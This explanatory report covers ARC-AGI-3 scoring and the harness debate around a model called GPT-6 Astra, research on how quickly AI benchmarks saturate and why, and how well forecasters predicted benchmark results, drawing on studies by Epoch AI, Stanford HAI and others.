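| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
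| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The bottom rows fit OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra did better with private reasoning off than with it set to low. With it off, Astra may have put more of its reasoning into the notes, which the harness kept.

The foundation defends the standard score as the better way to compare companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI argues for the other score because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. OpenAI has the better argument for comparing models with people, who remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation's concern is reasonable when models are compared with each other, and it now publishes both scores.

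Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models used different harnesses. OpenAI printed those scores side by side in its launch table, with a footnote about the settings. Constantin's title goes too far, though, because the harness can't account for all of the progress. On the standard harness, the record for OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. With retained reasoning, Sol had scored only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games.

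The choice of harness can also change which model comes first.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These models saturate the benchmark when they retain their reasoning. Their scores still differ under the standard harness, but those scores partly reflect how well a model takes notes.

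### How efficient was Astra?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept compact notes on where objects were, how they moved and which steps to take next. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games, but it concluded that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

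Astra was less efficient than the human testers when measured by cost per game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Chollet's formula divides by everything a system already knows and what it experiences during the task, not by actions or dollars alone. Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. The games are unusual enough to make much of that knowledge useless, but nobody can say exactly how much. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this kind from very little play, but weaker evidence that it is intelligent in Chollet's full sense.

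### The argument over "AGI"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra as the start of a "new era of artificial general intelligence", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 6 September Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived." The foundation called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

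The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, responded in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the main points. Marcus called his assessment very tentative. He found the result impressive, but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He expected many failures on open-ended work and wanted to know how robust the new ability was. He also felt vindicated because Astra's notes resembled the explicit symbolic models of the world that he had argued for years AI needed.

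Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Few people could do those, so Forrester has a point that the bar is high. But Marcus and Brundage published the list in December 2024, well before Astra. The list also includes learning almost any new video game within hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

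The 2026 contest is better evidence that a high score doesn't prove AGI. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, using an offline system built for the contest, and nobody suggests that the system is generally intelligent. The score alone doesn't show whether a system was specialised for the test. A general-purpose model that does well without special preparation is more impressive, which is why the foundation tries to exclude specialised systems from its official leaderboard.

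Chollet's benchmarks make more sense as tests that an AGI should pass than as tests that only an AGI could pass. A system that can't learn a simple game clearly lacks something people have. The name ARC-AGI makes the two kinds of test easy to confuse, and far more people see the name than read the foundation's caveats.

### Inventing instead of adapting

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. After Astra's result, the foundation said it was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed, because contestants must run their systems offline and publish their code.

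## How long do hard tests last, and why do they fall?

An AI system passed the threshold on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, but one matched people on ARC-AGI-3 after only about six months. Single cases can't show what is typical, so several research groups have studied many benchmarks at once. Their headline results are similar, with between a third and a half of benchmarks used up, but each group counted something different.

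### What counts as used up?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey, covering 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers only the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five developers' reports.

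| Study | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | Record scores rise early, then level off | 378 of 1,079 score curves (35%) |
| Deveci and Ataman | Some model scores at least 80% | 27 of 52 benchmarks (52%) |
| Akhtar and colleagues | The top five models score too close together | 29 of 60 benchmarks (48%) |

Only 51% of the benchmarks in the first survey attracted enough interest to have results from three or more dates. For benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year, Ott and colleagues plotted the record score over time and used software to group the curves by shape. Of these curves, 43% rose steadily, 35% levelled off early, and 22% stayed flat for a while before jumping.

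A curve can level off because scores have reached the ceiling, because progress has stopped, or because researchers have lost interest. The software grouped curves by shape, so it could put a benchmark stuck at 60% in the same group as one close to 100%. Missing data could also flatten a curve. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website had only about a third of all record results.

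An 80% threshold is simpler, but it means different things on different tests. On GPQA it is well above the experts' score, while on MMLU it is about ten points below the estimate for experts. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, 80% would be close to the highest achievable score because the answer key contains errors.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, says harder tests remain useful for "only a few years". Its evidence fits this better than its warning, in the same chapter, that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". On MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, the top 15 models were within about four points of each other by early 2026, and the leader had 91.2%. The report's main example for the warning is Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score rose 30 points in one year but reached only around 40%, far from saturation.

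A test's lifespan can more than double depending on whether it ends when a model overtakes experts or when the test is saturated. A model overtook experts on GPQA ten months after the test's release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, after two years.

### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a better model might still pull ahead.

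1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller effective number, √n.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

4. Divide the gap by this error to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and calculate

index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

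Suppose an exam has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 50% and the fifth-best scores 45%. The effective number of questions is √2,500 = 50, so the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(0.25/50 + 0.2475/50), or about 0.10. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives R = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The saturation index is exp(−R²) = exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, so the exam counts as highly saturated.

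With all 2,500 questions in the formula, the standard error is only 1.4 points. The five-point lead is then about 3.5 standard errors, and the index is almost zero. Depending on step 2, the same lead is either indistinguishable from noise or very unlikely to be chance.

Akhtar and colleagues included step 2 because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. Ordinary sampling error also leaves out some real noise, such as differences between runs or harnesses. But there is no particular reason for that noise to make a 2,500-question exam as imprecise as a 50-question one, and measuring it directly would be better.

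When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the calculation with full sample sizes, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed at the same level on their five-level saturation scale. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so it is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

The index also leaves out the second half of their definition. It has no separate term for the ceiling because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. LiveBench, a regularly updated test on which the best models scored about 79%, gets an index of 0.99. Applying the formula to the MMLU-Pro scores in Stanford HAI's report, where the leader answers nine in ten questions correctly, gives about 0.67, which is only moderate. The imaginary exam, on which the best model gets half the questions wrong, therefore counts as more saturated than MMLU-Pro. The 29 benchmarks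 probably include several on which progress had only stalled.

### Which tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were associated with saturation. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

The effect of size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 50% and 45%, the index is 0.95 for a 100-question test and 0.61 for a 10,000-question test. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but a larger test won't necessarily take longer to solve.

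Saturation is only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. If most tests saturated within months, nearly all of the old ones should have been saturated. Some may look less saturated than they are because nobody has updated their leaderboards. An old leaderboard with one recent model and four weak ones will show a wide gap between the top score and the rest.

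The study's most surprising result, that keeping the questions private made no difference, is too weak to count against private test sets. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of those four to be saturated instead of two, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Both are weak examples, because BIG-Bench Hard already had a harder replacement and a model had passed the ARC-AGI-2 threshold by June 2026. In slides presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that month, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) used the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough had ended. Measuring saturation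 at a single date can't distinguish a test that will stay hard from one that models will solve later.

### Have lifespans really shortened?

Deveci and Ataman found that of the benchmarks where models still scored below 80%, 60% dated from 2025 and another 32% from 2024. They describe this as rapid saturation, but models have had longer to solve older tests, so those would be more likely to have been solved even if progress had never sped up. They also write that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but by their own figures, ten of those benchmarks, more than a quarter, were still unsolved.

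A fairer comparison would count how many tests from each period fell within a fixed time, and would include those that haven't fallen. The main examples in AI's recent history allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Benchmark | Released | Milestone | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | 90% correct | 8 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | Human baseline | 14 months |
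| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Human baseline | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 85% threshold | 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Estimate for experts | 39 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 90% correct | 42 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | Expert baseline | 10 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 90% correct | 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Near its ceiling | Not yet, after 22 months |
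| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 85% threshold | At most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Human-level efficiency | 6 months |

Two of the six tests released before 2022 reached their milestone within two years. Four of the five later ones did, and the fifth isn't two years old yet. This suggests that lifespans have shortened, but the sample is tiny and the milestones differ. Short lifespans also aren't new, since GLUE fell faster than FrontierMath did.

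People probably overestimate how much faster hard tests fall now, because they tend to forget old tests that fell immediately, while recent ones that did are still in the news. People still talk about ImageNet and the first ARC partly because those tests stayed hard for years. Few outside the field remember BIG-Bench Hard, whose launch paper already reported a model that beat the average human rater.

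A famous test can also fall sooner because more people attempt it. Many of the obscure benchmarks in the survey by Ott and colleagues may remain unsolved only because hardly anyone tried them. The famous tests therefore aren't representative of all benchmarks, but they are a reasonable guide to what happens when a milestone benchmark gets the attention its makers want.

### Faster progress in general

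The simplest explanation is that models are getting better at everything, and faster than before. In that case, scores on very different tests should rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds this pattern in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. The best scores rose on every major benchmark, although they passed 90% at different times.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains how to put such results on one scale. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The calculation doesn't use dates, yet the estimated ability of models rises in a roughly straight line over time.

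Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

A doubling of speed should roughly halve the lifespan of a test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

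chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose every question on a test is equally difficult, and a model's ability must rise 20 points for its score to go from 10% to 90%. That takes 3.3 years if ability rises 6 points a year, and 1.4 years if it rises 14.

The same formula explains why scores often seem to shoot up. If ability grew at a constant 14 points a year, the score on this test would take more than nine months to rise from 1% to 10%, but less than nine months to rise from 25% to 75%. A sudden rise in scores therefore doesn't have to mean that ability is growing faster. Scores rise more gradually on tests whose questions vary more in difficulty, so those tests last longer.

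The evidence for general progress has two weaknesses. Epoch AI's index is made from benchmark scores, so anything that inflates many scores at once will look like a rise in ability. The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. One analysis by Epoch AI puts it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, while a measure by the evaluation group METR, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, began rising faster in October. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain.

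### Training on tasks that a program can check

Burnham describes three waves of saturation. Around the time of GPT-4, models solved many of the easier question-answering tests. Reasoning models then saturated several mathematics tests, and coding agents have since saturated software tasks. Each wave affected one kind of task, which suggests that when a test falls depends on what companies train their models to do as well as on the models' general ability. If only general ability mattered, tests would fall in order of difficulty, whatever their subject.

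Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checking. A model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each answer. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a program can easily check answers, as in mathematics and coding.

Most milestone benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, because their makers want cheap, reliable marking. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours, and calls it obsolete. A company can prepare for a benchmark without seeing its questions if it can generate thousands of similar problems and check the answers automatically.

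Epoch AI compared progress on four measures to find out whether the speed-up was general. Progress accelerated on three of them: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths, and a combination of mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress showed no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem and no outside tools.

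This is some of the best evidence against a purely general speed-up, because better all-round ability should have helped on WeirdML too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so they don't show what happened in subjects where answers are harder to check.

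A program can also score WeirdML, so models don't always master a task quickly just because its answers can be checked automatically. Reading analog clocks is another example, since anyone could generate and mark millions of clock pictures. According to figures from Stanford HAI, people read about nine in ten clocks correctly and the best model about half, even though models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies have had much stronger reasons to train for mathematics and code, and weak vision may also have held models back.

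The software benchmark MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how much a model can do with a precise specification. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can read the manual and run the original any number of times to compare outputs. Tom Adamczewski, the main developer, expected the tasks to be very hard. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* he says that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One of these was to rebuild a text-formatting program with about 16,000 lines of code, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

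### More computation per question

Reasoning models also use far more computation on each question, and MirrorCode's hardest tasks can take a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI points out that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation all arrived within a few months. We therefore can't use historical trends to separate their effects. We can't use the WeirdML result either, because its limit of five attempts both restricts computation and makes the task unlike those used in training.

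A better way to measure the effect of computation is to keep the model the same and change only the amount of computation. On ARC-AGI-1, extra computation alone raised o3's score above the threshold. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each question.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 |

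These are Epoch AI's index scores, and their margins of error overlap. If the differences are real, the Pro versions are ahead by two or three points, or about two or three months of progress at the recent rate. Extra computation can evidently change when a test falls by a few months, but it doesn't by itself explain two years of rising scores.

The first move from short answers to long reasoning may have mattered much more than this, but its effect is hard to isolate because models had to be trained to use the extra computation well. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with retained notes even when its private reasoning was turned off, which suggests that some of what models learn no longer depends on thinking for longer.

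### Leaked questions

The hardest recent tests don't show the pattern we would expect from contamination, which is that models do well on public tests but still struggle with fresh or private ones. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, OpenAI's models did at least as well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen as on the others, and the games that Astra solved in ARC-AGI-3 were private. The evidence from MirrorCode is less clear. Its tasks were unpublished, but a model may have seen the original programs' source code during training.

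Contamination is a more plausible explanation for high scores on older public tests. Deveci and Ataman conclude that researchers generally don't know whether high scores on these tests come from ability or from exposure to the questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software-repair tasks, increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the projects the tasks came from. Contamination probably shortened the lives of some tests, but it can't explain why models have also been solving new, unpublished questions.

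### Pressure to report gains

A company launching a model wants impressive scores, which gives it a reason to train on tasks similar to those in the test, pay for more computation or be careless about leaks. The effect of this incentive is hard to measure separately because it acts through the other causes. If the effect is large, the tests that companies advertise most should saturate sooner than comparable tests they ignore.

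Akhtar and colleagues looked for such a pattern but didn't find one. After they allowed for a benchmark's age, its saturation had almost no correlation with how often it appeared in developers' reports (0.05) and a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with its citations (0.22). But they had chosen most of their benchmarks because developers used them often, so they were mostly comparing popular tests with slightly more popular ones. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what happens to tests that companies ignore.

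The evidence that companies tune models for a particular ranking is more direct. Stanford HAI reports that critics faulted Meta in 2025 for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to rank higher on leaderboards. They also suspected that Meta had trained the model on test questions, and the company disputed the claims. Another analysis in the same report found that training on data from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, improved results on tests derived from Arena.

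Pressure also affects which scores the public sees. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less often or drop it. A company that has scored 95% has little to gain from announcing 96%, so it moves on to a newer test with more room to improve. This makes benchmarks seem to turn over faster than they would if companies kept reporting the same ones.

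## How well did forecasters foresee the fall of hard tests?

Benchmark scores are well suited to forecasting because anyone can check them on an agreed date. Early predictions about AI were mostly remarks and wagers, such as the chess bet that David Levy won in 1978. Since 2021, researchers have collected probabilistic forecasts of benchmark scores and compared them with the results.

### A contest on four benchmarks

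In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, including a 90% interval, which should contain the true result nine times in ten.

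| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four results were independent, forecasters with accurate intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. The forecasters may not have tried hard, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Google's Minerva had already reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast in 2022.

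The miss on MATH looked worse because Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published one day later. It is fairer to compare when forecasters expected a given score with when models reached it. The forecasters expected 52% in 2025, which had surprised Steinhardt because it seemed very optimistic, and models reached almost that score three years early.

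In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th, so both were near the middle of his range. Forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus were slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would come from simply combining two existing methods.

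### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and could then revise their answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers became known first, including four about AI tests.

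| Test | Superforecasters' probability of what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear, because better language models caused all of them. A forecaster who misjudged language models in general would have been wrong on every row.

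The experts did better on AI, but this may reflect optimism about their own fields rather than greater insight. Such optimism helps when progress is fast. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

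The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A rule that assumed no change did as well as they did. But many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, and assuming no change would have failed badly on MATH.

### Eight per cent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers on the risks of AI, also disagreed publicly about the Olympiad. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and looked for a question on which their predictions would differ and which would be settled soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which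 Christiano treated as 16%.

Both thought gold was unlikely, so saying who was "right" requires a scoring rule. Christiano used a logarithmic one, which charges each forecaster a penalty of

−log₂(probability given to what happened),

measured in bits. A forecaster who was certain of the right answer pays nothing, and one who said 50% pays 1 bit either way. The table also scores the tournament's forecasts on its similar question.

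| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Penalty if AI wins gold | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Gold puts Yudkowsky exactly 1 bit ahead of Christiano, who had given it half the probability. Without it, Christiano would have been ahead by about an eighth of a bit. These uneven stakes are fair because each forecaster would come out ahead on average if his own probability was right, Christiano by 0.04 bits if the true chance was 8% and Yudkowsky by 0.05 bits if it was 16%. Neither could improve his expected score by stating a probability he didn't believe.

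Two language models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Every real forecaster in the table, including Yudkowsky, did worse on this question than someone who said 50%. A 16% forecast could still have been reasonable, since events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six. The result also involved some luck. Epoch AI notes that the Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which both models failed to solve. Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which looks much better in light of the 2025 result.

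Christiano explained his error in a comment on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* (2025), shortly before the contest, when the market stood at 45%. A former Olympiad contestant, he called it a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had first guessed that gold was well over five years away, then raised the probability after reading past problems and checking the scores needed for a medal. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, so it wasn't a fair sample of his own forecasts. In 2022, Christiano had said that the bet would reveal little about their original argument over smooth progress, because there was hardly any trend in Olympiad results to extend.

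### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, produced much better forecasts. In it, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
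|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3's result of about 25%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this result exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers.

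Todd made a worse forecast when he had more information. In August 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

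Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel of experts and superforecasters, so the panel expected less in mid-2025 than AI Digest's followers had expected months earlier. The panel may have been sensibly cautious because Epoch AI had by then tested the released version of o3 and got only about 10%, which made OpenAI's figure look inflated.

Todd is also scoring his own forecasts, and he had argued publicly that very powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that progress was fast. But he reports his forecasts as numbers, and the errors are too large to be explained by generous scoring. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three fell within his stated range and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expect in six months usually takes six to eighteen months.

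Even very recent forecasts have gone out of date quickly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the same panel predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3 to 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast a similar measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that her forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

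Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI's agents did it in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

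Many other forecasts have been wrong because they expected progress too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

*2025 in AI predictions* gives more recent examples. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That forecast was wrong, but only about nine months early, whereas the median researcher was off by almost three decades.

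AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of those, an Olympiad gold by 2025, came true. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Geoffrey Hinton, who made the prediction about radiologists, has since admitted that he was wrong, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. Neither the Archive nor the Ledger can show how often people are too optimistic, because the Archive collects incorrect predictions and the Ledger picks the most prominent ones.

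Most of these failures were about jobs or human-level intelligence in general, while the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about test scores. A model can get better at reading scans without replacing the people who read them as part of their job. The pattern has exceptions. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Some forecasts of test scores were also too high, including the one for SWE-bench Verified and, for models without tools, the prediction in the Humanity's Last Exam paper.

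### Why did they get it wrong?

Many people extrapolate benchmark scores in a straight line, although scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Todd says he made this mistake and didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% represents far more progress than one from 10% to 12%.

The standard formula for test scores shows why. If a model's ability rises steadily and the questions are equally hard, its odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor each year. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. The same amount of progress takes a score from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to only 95%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one year, a straight line would put it at 16% six years later, while the formula would put it at 75%.

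On FrontierMath, a curve through 2% in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025 would have predicted nearly 90% by September 2026. This is close to the actual score of 94%, although corrections to the answer key account for part of the rise. Such curves are also easy to misuse. Some respondents in the AI Digest survey reasoned that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon be near its maximum, and their forecasts were too high.

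New methods behind Minerva raised the top score on MATH from 7% to 50%, a jump that forecasters could not have predicted by extending a smooth curve. Superforecasters who answered before they knew of Minerva gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Christiano thought a more traditional theorem prover was most likely to win an Olympiad gold, in a year when 28 or fewer of the 42 points were enough for gold. The models that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote proofs in ordinary language.

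Listing possible improvements helps forecasters, but they will still miss some. When Steinhardt checked his reasoning about MATH a year later, he found he had named most of the right sources of progress but forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. He had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, and most of them did. He concluded that forecasters should allow for "other" causes they can't name.

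Forecasters also have to guess whether a recent change of pace will last. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for the faster trend and for the shape of the curve, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

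Forecasters may also have believed too readily that a test was as hard as its makers and their experts suggested. Prominent mathematicians expected FrontierMath's research problems to last for years, and some people who underestimated progress on Cybench mentioned its difficulty without explaining how they turned that into a number. The evidence for this cause is weaker, though, because Humanity's Last Exam itself predicted that scores would rise rapidly, and Christiano overestimated the Olympiad's difficulty from his own experience.

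People don't always overrate the difficulty of their own work. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033). By July 2026 the best systems were already about level with superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the margins of error were too wide to say that AI had pulled ahead.

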